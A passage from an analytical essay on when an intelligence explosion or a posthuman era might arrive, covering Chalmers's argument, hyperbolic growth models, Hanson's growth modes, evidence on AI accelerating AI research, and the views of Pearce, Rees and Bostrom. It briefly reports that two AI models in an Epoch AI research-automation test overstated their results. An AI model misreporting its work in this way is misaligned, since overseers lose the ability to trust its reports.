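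Yudkowsky later dropped the hardware premise but kept Good's mechanism. He writes on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". The Institute's priorities also changed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the Institute's aim as reducing the risk that an intelligence explosion ends in catastrophe. This concern does not depend on when the explosion happens, because a sudden change would leave little time to prepare at any date.

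The message from 1996 also announced a page on "Algernon's Law", Yudkowsky's rule that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, since natural selection would already have made any easy and harmless improvement. The rule has exceptions, because modern people have plentiful food and medicine and can tolerate changes that their ancestors could not. Still, it is a reason to expect human brains to be harder to improve than machines, which natural selection has never optimised.

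### Chalmers's centuries and decades

Chalmers separated the date from the explosion more carefully than anyone before him. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- there will be AI before long;
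- if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after;
- if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate effort to stop the work. He defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He concludes that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, perhaps allowing an extra century for the later steps.

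Both sides of the dispute about posthumans can accept Chalmers's conclusion, since a superintelligence in either 2060 or 2300 would satisfy it. His personal estimate was narrower. Writing in 2010, he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He distrusted hardware trends because he considered software the main bottleneck, and said nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

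His arguments for the first premise show that human-level AI is possible, but they are little help in predicting when it will arrive. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. Another is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to human intelligence, and "much faster" than that could still be a very long time.

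The second premise depends on people building the first human-level AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which makes the premise look more plausible now than it did in 2010.

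The argument then depends on the third premise, and specifically on the claim, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his own example of how this could fail, a 10 per cent gain in one generation allows only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains would never total more than about 21 per cent, however many generations followed.

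If the thesis holds and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to reach 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold. At two years per generation, that is almost a century. If each generation also runs twice as fast as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series, it takes less than four years. Good's three steps are therefore not enough to show even that the explosion would be abrupt, and Chalmers supports "soon after" with a separate premise, that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

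He also considers people with enhanced brains. If their enhancements include non-biological parts, such as implants, he counts them as AI+, and they too might find better enhancements. But biological tissue is slow, and the brain's architecture may impose other limits. He suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core is "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

How an intelligence explosion would affect human beings depends on which abilities rise together. Chalmers restates the argument for an explosion without relying on a single measure of intelligence. His version requires one ability that can amplify itself, as programming ability might, and another that people care about and that rises with it. He finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. An explosion in programming ability could produce superintelligent machines long before it produced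 the happy posthumans Pearce wants.

The economist Robin Hanson complained about the timescale in *When Is “Soon”?* on Overcoming Bias. He has debated these ideas with Yudkowsky, and they agree that machine intelligence is coming and will matter a great deal, but disagree about whether one machine in a basement could take over the world in a weekend. Hanson thought that Chalmers was inspired by such scenarios while trying to appear more general. The complaint about the timescale is fair when applied to the word "explosion", since a change spread over several decades might look more like another industrial revolution.

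### Growth that reaches infinity

The difference between fast and runaway growth is mathematically precise. A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is proportional to its present size (dx/dt = kx). Its doubling time is constant, and although it eventually exceeds any given number, it is finite on every date.

If a quantity x grows in proportion to the square of its size, then dx/dt = kx². The solution is a hyperbola, x = 1/(k(T − t)), which reaches infinity at the finite time T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

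A quantity that grows exponentially at 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years. If it instead grows hyperbolically from the same initial rate, it doubles after 25 years, then after another twelve and a half, then after about six more, and becomes infinite in year 50. If the initial rate is 1 per cent, it becomes infinite in year 100. The form of the equation guarantees that such a date exists, but the date itself has to be calculated from measurements. No physical quantity actually becomes infinite, so T is best understood as the time by which the equation must have stopped applying.

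Bostrom's condition for runaway growth is that intelligence must grow faster than the difficulty of making the next improvement. Suppose each improvement doubles the designers' ability. If the next doubling takes twice as much work, the better designers finish it in the same time as before, and growth is exponential. If it takes less than twice as much, the doublings keep getting quicker and their total duration is finite. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows even though the designers keep getting better.

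### The population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population spanning almost two thousand years. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can be better at keeping itself alive. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, with a stated error of about five and a half years, and they called the date doomsday. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

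That day has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. For decades the forecast didn't look absurd. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still slightly above the formula's prediction in 1994. For 2000 the formula predicted about 6.9 billion people, but there were 6.1 billion. For 2023 it predicted 47 billion, almost six times the real number.

*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) places the visible divergence earlier, in the late 1970s. The two accounts are compatible. Population was above the curve around 1980, but its growth rate had already begun to fall, and it would have had to keep rising to follow the curve.

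The fit failed because rising wealth stopped speeding up population growth. Previously, more people had produced more ideas, which had led to more food and wealth, which had allowed more children to survive. Equitable Growth, an economic research organisation, reports that population growth rose closely with average income from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. After that, in one country after another, richer people chose to have fewer children. In Chalmers's terms, this was a motivational defeater, because people could have kept population growth on the curve but did not want to.

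Biology would have stopped hyperbolic population growth soon afterwards in any case. A hyperbola's doubling time is always half the time remaining before it reaches infinity, so in late 2016 the human population would have needed to double within five years. Yakovenko argues that hyperbolic growth had to break down once its timescale approached the length of a human life. An AI system can copy itself in far less time than a child takes to grow up, so the corresponding limit for machines would come much later. The time needed to build chips and power stations is more likely to limit their growth.

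A curve that fits past population well can still predict it badly, as Yakovenko's refitted data show. He finds that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 fits world population well from 1700 to 2000, but fails within the next couple of decades. A slower curve fits better before 1700, so the original paper was partly wrong to find two thousand years of steady acceleration. He predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. United Nations demographers, in their 2024 revision, expected a peak of more than ten billion in the 2080s. Their projections deserve more trust than another curve fitted to the total, because they are based on births and deaths by age and country.

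### Hanson's growth modes

Once greater wealth no longer led to larger populations, population was no longer a good measure of human capability. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) instead used total world output over two million years. It compared a single hyperbola with a sequence of exponential growth modes. Hanson's preferred sequence differed from the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the hyperbola, which also reached infinity in 2004.

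| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size, for comparison | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Projected next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Probably within a century |

Each new mode in the table grew more than a hundred times as fast as its predecessor. Hanson derived the last row by assuming that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. If the new mode first became noticeable in 2041 and met no limits, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He did not identify what would drive the new mode, but he thought the cause might be machines replacing most human labour.

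The date is much less certain than the table suggests. If industry multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Matching the growth of animal brains gives 2072, and other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. When Hanson tested the method on data up to 1900, it gave almost the same doubling time for industry but put the start of industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates timing less reliably than growth rates.

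Hanson's other work from the same year widens the range further, though it draws on the same broad history. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) suggested that within about 50 years the economy might shift to doubling every one month to four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he modelled the supply of and demand for investment and put the fast growth mode at around 2150.

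The preferred model also fits recent growth poorly. It gives the farming and industrial modes equal weight in 2020, which implies that the economy should by then have been doubling about every twelve and a half years, but world output actually takes about twenty years to double. The growth of the past quarter-century therefore gives little support to the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, on which the projection of a future doubling time of a few weeks depends. Hanson's alternative model has an industrial doubling time of 15 years, and its projected doubling time for the next mode could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

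The ancient data are thin as well. For the whole period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two population estimates drawn mainly from genetic evidence. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher who built a later model of this kind concedes that "the data are so bad" that sophisticated mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal argument. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which continues the line of work from von Foerster and Hanson, argues only that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so the present one might too, but nobody can be sure. The record can support little more than that. It shows that growth has accelerated enormously more than once, which weakens any forecast that treats today's rate as permanent, but three transitions are too few to predict when a fourth would happen.

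### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

Economists have measured something close to the difficulty in Bostrom's condition. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across the American economy. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the economy as a whole, research effort has to double every thirteen years to keep growth constant.

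Whether these figures count against an explosion depends on which series one uses. The number of researchers rose eighteenfold over roughly 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If machines did the research and their ability doubled with every doubling of density, it would grow much faster than the difficulty of the research. Starting from two years per doubling, the whole series of doublings would take less than five years.

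The result is the opposite for the whole economy. If productivity grows at 1.7 per cent a year, it doubles in about 41 years, and the research effort needed to sustain that growth rises about ninefold over the same period. Researchers who became only twice as able in that time would fall further behind with each doubling of productivity.

As in Kurzweil's case, the data support rapid change in computing far more than in everything else. The calculation for chips is optimistic, however, since doubling a chip's transistors doesn't necessarily make a researcher twice as good. The calculation for the economy is too pessimistic, because a growing economy can also build more machine researchers.

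Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that some models produce runaway growth if machines take over every task. If some essential tasks remain hard to automate, they limit growth. Suppose that AI does 90 per cent of the work in a research project instantly, while the other tenth takes as long as before. The project then runs only ten times as fast, however clever the AI becomes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to the history of American automation. The model projects that growth will accelerate slowly over the coming decades, because the tasks that people still perform limit output.

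Bottlenecks are a strong objection to predictions of infinite growth, but a weaker one to predictions that posthumans will arrive early. If research as a whole ran ten times as fast, someone who thinks posthumans are 500 years of ordinary research away could expect them within about 50 years of the speed-up. Bottlenecks would rule out posthumans this century only if they were severe and affected the particular research that posthumans require.

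### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All this was theory in 2010, but AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, so researchers can measure the early part of Good's loop.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when what it calls the automated coder will arrive, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters' dates were slightly earlier still in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and they judged that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario they had published the year before.

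The later update includes a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding at the leading companies twice as fast as it would be without AI, and that this gain in speed, now 100 per cent, doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder when coding is twenty times as fast as it would be without AI. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from the middle of 2026 gives a date in the spring of 2028.

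The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 4 per cent, from a study by the evaluation group METR, as roughly a lower bound, and starting there the same calculation gives almost four years. Employees at Anthropic estimated in a survey that they worked four times as fast, and the survey trend, corrected for an unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. With those figures the calculation gives nine months. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All of these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down.

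An automated coder would still be a long way from superintelligence. The forecasters have also slowed their model's later stages, because they had neglected the time developers need to train new models before benefiting from better algorithms. Training time is the same kind of fixed delay that undermines Yudkowsky's four-year sum.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

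A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to disagree. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. But AI might help a great deal with each model without changing the overall trend, if improvements are also getting harder to find. The October report deserves more weight on whether progress is accelerating, because it included measurements.

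Inventing new methods matters more to an intelligence explosion than writing code, and the results on that were poor. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores reveal little about their ability to invent one.

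At the end of 2026, AI was doing much of the labour of AI research without clearly accelerating it. One would expect this if people remain the bottleneck, but also shortly before they stop being one. Hyperbolic growth looks unremarkable until late in the process. The evidence counts against the view that an intelligence explosion is already under way, but it does little to show whether one would begin in the 2030s or the 2080s.

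In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This argument applies especially to altered people. A company can use a better AI system for research as soon as it is trained, whereas a brain implant has to go through trials and regulatory review before people can decide whether to have it.

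## Arguments for a distant posthuman era

Most people who expect a long wait for posthumans think they are possible and accept the direction of technological change, but doubt its speed. Only Pearce defends a late date in detail, and his date is for the end of all suffering. Rees also thinks in centuries but offers little argument for that timescale. Other cautious writers object to confident early dates or to the goal itself, or make arguments that would fit almost any date.

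People who expect posthumans this century answer nearly all of these arguments by saying that AI will soon do the research. In 2025, an interviewer suggested to Pearce that, given superintelligence, advances that one might expect to take millennia "could happen almost immediately". This is a strong reply to those who expect a long wait because the science is hard, but a much weaker one where the delay comes from what people want or will allow.

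### Posthumans in deep time

In "The Last Judgment" (1927), the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a broadcast to infants on Venus, some forty million years from now, recounting the end of the Earth. By the year five million, Haldane's humans live for about three thousand years, well past Bostrom's threshold for a posthuman condition, and have almost entirely removed their sense of pain. They are content, and they stop evolving. Much later, when the Moon is due to break up, a minority breed themselves for life on Venus. Within ten thousand years they produce a race that can live on a tenth of the Earth's oxygen pressure, and their descendants acquire two new senses and merge into a kind of super-organism.

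Haldane took his time scale from natural history. He thought he could imagine people forty million years ahead, because our ancestors forty million years ago were already mammals, but not four hundred million years ahead, because our ancestors that long ago were fish. His story was soon wrong about the speed of technology. In it, nobody has returned alive from the Moon by the year eight million, but real astronauts did so 42 years after he published it. Biology also accounts for little of the delay in the story, where millions of years pass mainly because hardly anyone wants to change.

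In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined surgery transforming people. He thought that altering heredity, Haldane's favoured method, was bound to be slow and would eventually reach the limits of flesh and blood. His future people live in ordinary bodies for 60 to 120 years. Surgeons then move the brain into a rigid cylinder with an artificial blood supply and attach new limbs and sense organs to its nerves. The brain might last three hundred years, or perhaps a thousand.

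Bernal called this account a fable and dated it only "sooner or later". Elsewhere in the book, he gave his general scheme, in which people turn themselves into one or more new species, "about an even chance". He noted that experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive on its own, and reckoned this was three-quarters of the way to doing the same for a person. Almost a century later, no surgeon has given anyone the life he described, so having completed most of the foreseeable steps is a poor guide to how much time remains.

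The British novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon imagined the longest timescale. His *Last and First Men* (1930) follows a series of human species, several of which design their successors. The sequel, *Last Men in London*, places one of these later species on Neptune two billion years from now. Its narrator grants that progress has sped up bewilderingly, but denies that minds must therefore be near the peak of their development. He says the advances they have still to attempt are far more complex and dangerous than any they have made so far.

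Stapledon warned in his preface that he was writing myth and that real prophecy was futile except in the simplest matters, so none of these books is much evidence for a late date. But his idea that collapses of civilisation could delay posthumans still applies even with AI. His third human species tries repeatedly to remake itself, at intervals of thousands or hundreds of thousands of years, and its civilisation collapses many times before one attempt succeeds. AI can shorten such a project by speeding up research, but that doesn't help people whose laboratories have been destroyed.

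### "Thousands or millions of years?"

By the end of the century, transhumanists were responding directly to the view that posthumans were far in the future. Question 6.2 of their movement's FAQ was whether the developments they expected would take thousands or millions of years, and version 3.0 of the *Transhumanist FAQ* still includes it.

Bostrom begins his answer in the 2003 version by saying that the timing is hard to predict. People reached the Moon sooner than most had expected, but engineers still hadn't developed fusion power after half a century. Technical obstacles can arise unexpectedly, and progress depends on funding, which depends on politics and the economy. He thought one could often give good reasons to believe that somebody would eventually develop a technology, but could only make an informed guess about when.

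Bostrom reported that the vast majority of transhumanists expected both superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within a hundred years. He thought past mistakes could not settle the matter, because some predictions were too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Wilbur Wright reportedly said in 1901 that nobody would master flight within a thousand years, and he flew in 1903, but one could list just as many promised breakthroughs that never came. Bostrom preferred to study what physics and engineering allow. That method can show that a machine is possible, but not when it will be built.

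His only argument for this century in particular is that, by many indicators, science and technology had doubled about every 15 years since the late nineteenth century, so only an abrupt reversal could prevent the expected changes from coming in the twenty-first. At that pace, they grow about a hundredfold in a century. But nobody knows whether posthumans require a hundred times as much science as people had in 2000, or ten thousand times as much. If they require ten thousand times as much, the same doubling rate would put their arrival around 2200.

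In 2003, Bostrom saw more disagreement about the feasibility and timing of superintelligence than of nanotechnology. Since then, AI has advanced enormously, but no one has built the general-purpose molecular factories he had in mind. The FAQ's case for posthumans this century now depends heavily on AI to develop that nanotechnology.

### Pearce's reasons for centuries

Pearce lowered his estimate from a thousand years in 1995 to a few centuries by the time of his comment at The New Atlantis, and in 2025 he still expected "at least several centuries".

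He never derived the original figure from anything. *Timescales of the Hedonistic Imperative* (2014), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, reproduces passages from his 1995 book. In them he admits that his timescales may well be wrong and that even a relatively predictable triumph, such as the end of ageing, has only a vague date. He also writes that extrapolating present trends is "bound to mislead", which counts against Kurzweil's method but also leaves his own estimate of a thousand years unsupported.

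The 2025 interview is much more informative, because Pearce gives reasons there and hardly any of them concern the difficulty of the science:

- Genes for suffering will persist indefinitely unless all prospective parents, everywhere, agree to edit the genomes of their children.
- Editing embryos for reproduction has stalled since the scandal over He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018.
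- Meat grown from cells is reaching supermarkets painfully slowly, and factory farming is still spreading.
- Even after most people give up meat from animals, somebody must close the last slaughterhouse.
- Humanity would then have to consent to re-engineering wild nature, or at least acquiesce in it.

Pearce once thought the biology was harder than he does now. In 1995 he did not foresee gene drives, which are engineered genes that an animal passes to nearly all its offspring instead of about half. A drive can spread through a wild population even if it puts its carriers at a disadvantage, so in principle biologists could alter a whole species by releasing some modified members. He says this idea would have struck him then as "biologically illiterate". Gene drives make his goal look much more feasible, but he still expects it to take centuries because they do not secure consent.

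This is why the reply about AI changes Pearce's estimate less than one might expect. Suppose his thousand years consisted of five hundred years of research and five hundred of persuasion, legislation and waiting for edited children to be born. Instant research would still leave five hundred years. AI might also be very persuasive, and Pearce expects it will soon argue for abolishing suffering better than he can. But people can resist good arguments for a long time, and he thinks shifts in what the public will tolerate are hard to predict.

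The obstacles Pearce lists make it hard to remove suffering from every creature. They are much smaller obstacles to creating the first posthuman, which requires a few willing people and a permissive country, not the agreement of all parents or the reform of every ecosystem. In the abstract of his 1995 book, Pearce predicts that the world's last unpleasant experience will be a precisely dateable event. His forecast of when suffering will end can be right even if the first posthumans arrive early.

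The 2026 essay gives somewhat different grounds for pessimism. Pearce worries about catastrophic war between states with weapons of mass destruction, and thinks natural selection has left human males inclined towards territorial aggression. He also says he has no detailed genetic blueprint for ending ageing, though he believes he has one for happiness. He thinks today's old people probably will not reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

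Pearce writes more hopefully that AI could bring the whole programme within reach "later this century and beyond", but that phrase covers a very wide range of dates. He thinks early and mature superintelligence might differ more than humans and beetles do. Someone could therefore accept that the earliest forms will appear before 2100 and still place most of what he describes many centuries later.

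### Whether the posthumans could be machines

Pearce and Rees both give timescales of centuries, but they expect almost opposite kinds of posthuman. Rees thinks machines will dominate the long-term future, while Pearce denies that a digital computer could ever be a conscious mind.

Pearce starts from an unusual version of physicalism, the view that only physical things exist. He suggests that the physical world in itself consists of experience, so even its smallest parts have some trace of it. The puzzle is then how these traces combine. He asks why a brain with about 86 billion neurons is not just that many separate specks of experience. Phenomenal binding somehow joins them, so that people see a whole room at once.

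He argues that classical physics cannot explain binding. But in quantum mechanics, a superposition (a combination of several possible states) counts as one state, not a collection of parts, and he proposes that superpositions in the brain unify experience. A digital computer works only because its engineers suppress such effects and keep every 1 and 0 distinct. He asks the reader to imagine replacing each 1 and 0 with a speck of experience and then running the program as before. However fast or complex the program, he says, the result is still a heap of specks, even if the program copies a human brain in full.

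He then extends the argument from consciousness to intelligence. He reasons that experience must affect the brain, because otherwise people could not talk about it. A machine without unified experience would also be unable to explore what experiences are possible, which he regards as a vast field of knowledge. It could therefore be extremely capable without being what he calls a full-spectrum superintelligence.

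Pearce acknowledges that this is a minority position. Physicists generally expect superpositions in warm, wet tissue to break down far faster than neurons fire, which leaves them little time to hold a scene together. Pearce's argument from talk is also harder to sustain now that language models discuss consciousness fluently. He considers these models "zombies", systems that behave intelligently without experience. If a zombie can talk about consciousness, such talk alone doesn't show that experience causes it. He could answer that the models learned to talk this way from conscious people, but that wouldn't show that producing the words requires consciousness.

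Pearce proposes that experimenters test his account by looking for interference patterns from quantum states in the nervous system and checking whether they match the structure of experience. If the patterns did not match, his account would fail. He accepts that if digital minds turn out to be possible after all, they could suffer, and his whole project would have to change.

If Pearce is right, two of the three routes in the FAQ's definition are closed, since neither a synthetic AI nor an uploaded brain could be a posthuman in his sense. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast would then be for a very good tool rather than a posthuman. But the argument about binding doesn't rule out an unconscious machine designing a gene therapy or a brain implant, and Pearce's own hope for this century depends on AI doing something of the kind. His theory of mind separates the arrival of such AI from the arrival of posthumans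 without showing that a long time must pass between them.

In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of "wet" brains, that people may already be close to those limits, and that silicon isn't bound by them. Once robots can interpret their surroundings as well as people do, he sees no more reason to dismiss them as zombies than to dismiss other people. He expects the posthuman era to be mostly inorganic and to take place largely in space, which suits machines better than the Earth does.

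For Rees, then, progress in AI is direct evidence about when posthumans will come, and it counts against an estimate in centuries. He wrote in 2015, before the language models that surprised Pearce. Someone who shares Rees's view of machines and accepts the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts of automated coding has good reason to make his estimate much earlier. The change should be smaller for someone who shares Pearce's view of machines, because people would still have to alter living brains.

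### Centuries, and a start on Mars

Rees says few people doubt that machines will surpass more and more distinctively human abilities, or enhance them through implants. In his view, the dispute is about how fast this will happen. Those he calls "the cautious amongst us" expect it to take centuries, while others expect decades.

He does not argue for a timescale of centuries, because the timing hardly matters for his purpose. Either way, the change is very brief compared with the Darwinian selection that produced humanity, and it takes less than a millionth of the time still ahead. The Sun has about five billion years left, and a millionth of that is five thousand years, so a posthuman era could begin in 2045 or 4045 and still fit the comparison. This is a good argument against treating present-day humans as the end point of evolution, but it gives no reason to favor this century over a later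 one.

In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees thinks that the posthuman era will probably begin on Mars. He expects governments on Earth to restrict genetic modification and cyborg technology on ethical and prudential grounds, but pioneers on Mars would be out of reach of those rules. They would also have a much stronger motive to change themselves or their children, because the planet is so hostile to unmodified bodies.

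If that is correct, posthumans can't arrive until a settlement is large and independent enough to ignore the Earth's laws and run its own advanced medicine. Rees doesn't derive a date from this, but it is a prerequisite that Kurzweil's timetable lacks. AI could speed up rocket design and medical research, but it would help less with launch costs, the time people need to build a town, and the wait of about 26 months between close approaches of Mars and the Earth.

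Hanson finds the Martian scenario implausible. In *On the Future by Rees*, his Overcoming Bias review of Rees's 2018 book, he argues that businesses and people gain so much from being near one another that most activity will stay on Earth until the planet fills up, and that much posthuman change could happen before then. Altered humans would have large competitive advantages on Earth too, so he sees no reason why regulators should succeed in restricting them here and fail only in space. He suspects that Rees is trying to reassure readers that the change needn't disturb them if they stay on Earth.

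Hanson is more convincing about location. A company or country that could make its workers much cleverer would have strong reasons to do so, and would find far more patients, surgeons and money on Earth than on Mars. If posthumans don't have to emerge on Mars first, they could plausibly arrive sooner. But Pearce's example of embryo editing shows that competition doesn't always overcome regulation. Rees could be right that the law will slow the process on Earth, even if he is wrong about who escapes it.

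A second criticism suggests a later arrival. Rees has "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences in a few centuries will have any emotional resonance with us. Hanson expects a lot, because minds and institutions have enormous inertia. At each step, people have an incentive to adopt the changes that fit best with what already exists. If so, early enhancements may produce people who are much more capable but still recognisably human. The FAQ's definition requires beings who are no longer clearly human, so it could then take longer to satisfy than a measure of raw ability.

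Rees is also less committed to a distant date than his reputation suggests. In another passage Hanson quotes, he writes that if present technical trends continue unimpeded, some people now alive could attain a limited immortality by downloading their thoughts and memories into a machine. He doubts whether the result would be the same person, but it would still be an enormous departure from ordinary human life, and it would happen much sooner than centuries from now.

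### Why "eventually" is not a date

Bostrom's case is more systematic than Rees's and concerns the long run. In *The Future of Humanity*, he proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if people do not effectively stop doing science and developing technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour the sand determines which corner fills first, but the whole box will fill if they keep pouring.

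He names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult to produce with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continues. He adds that having a capability does not mean using it. A civilisation could therefore know how to make posthumans and decline to make any.

To expect humanity to level off below the posthuman condition, one needs an explanation of what stops it. Bostrom considers three:

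1. *Physical law.* He sees no fundamental obstacle, since known physics appears to permit the beings and societies he has in mind.
2. *Difficulty.* If the work divides into a long series of feasible steps, difficulty only makes it slow. It would stop people for good only if every route required very complex systems that tolerate no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts. The barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike.
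3. *Unwillingness.* People would have to give up the research everywhere, including in secret, and keep to the decision for tens of thousands of years. They would also have to enforce it without tools, such as global mind control, that would themselves transform the human condition.

Bostrom then asks sceptics whether they doubt that these technologies are feasible at all, or only that they will come soon. If a sceptic says never, he asks whether that means not in 50 years, not in 200 or not in 10,000.

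The challenge is effective against the claim that posthumans will never arrive, but it doesn't weaken the case for a distant arrival. Pearce can answer that he doubts only the timescale and keep his forecast of centuries. Bostrom says at this stage of the argument that he is not much concerned with timescales. The second explanation even gives a reason to expect a late date, because a long series of feasible steps may take a very long time.

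Bostrom adds that the cumulative probability of posthumanity only rises as time passes. In one sense this is true of any event, since the chance that it has happened by 2200 cannot be lower than the chance that it has happened by 2100. The more interesting claim is that the probability keeps rising towards a high level. Whether it reaches that level this century depends on the yearly chance, as three invented values show.

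| Chance of reaching posthumanity in any one year | By the end of 2100 | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 52% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 10% | 63% |

The top row is a twenty-first-century forecast, though only just, and the other two are distant-future forecasts. Someone could believe any of the three and still accept all of Bostrom's argument, because it gives the shape of the curve but not the number that determines the date.

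The probability that posthumanity eventually arrives also need not approach certainty. If the chance is 10 per cent this century and halves with each new century for as long as posthumanity has not arrived, the cumulative probability never reaches 19 per cent. Bostrom similarly argues that civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover will eventually break out of the cycle, unless the chance of doing so shrinks towards zero fast enough.

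Extinction is the main alternative to posthumanity, since its cumulative probability also rises over time and it is irreversible. If each had a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, humanity would have about an even chance of ever becoming posthuman. If AI made both ten times as likely in any year, the odds would stay about even, but one or the other would happen about ten times sooner. Bostrom himself says that superintelligence may pose grave risks, so the reply that AI will do the research can be a sound reason to expect an early outcome, but not necessarily a good one.

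### Hopes for one's own lifetime

In *The Transhumanist Test of Faith*, the sociologist Steve Fuller (2018) is generally optimistic that science and technology are heading where transhumanists want them to go. But he warns that the changes may not come as soon as Kurzweil and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey have predicted "or hoped".

His evidence is the history of ideas. He says people eventually make real any idea they conceive, but that the most important ones have taken between 500 and 2,000 years. The mathematician Norbert Wiener traced the idea of artificial intelligence to Talmudic discussions of the Golem, an artificial man. Medieval alchemists wanted to create life from non-living matter, and Renaissance writers speculated about space travel.

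This is a weak basis for a forecast. Fuller's first claim is hard to test, because people forget most of the ideas that came to nothing. The result also depends on the starting date. Counting 500 to 2,000 years from Bernal's book gives a date between 2429 and 3929, but if the count starts with the Golem, AI has arrived roughly on schedule. The search for immortality goes back at least to the Epic of Gilgamesh, around 2000 BC, so even at the upper end of Fuller's range it should have succeeded about two thousand years ago. Fuller also accepts that the time from conception to realisation has shrunk over history, and machines that do research could shrink it further.

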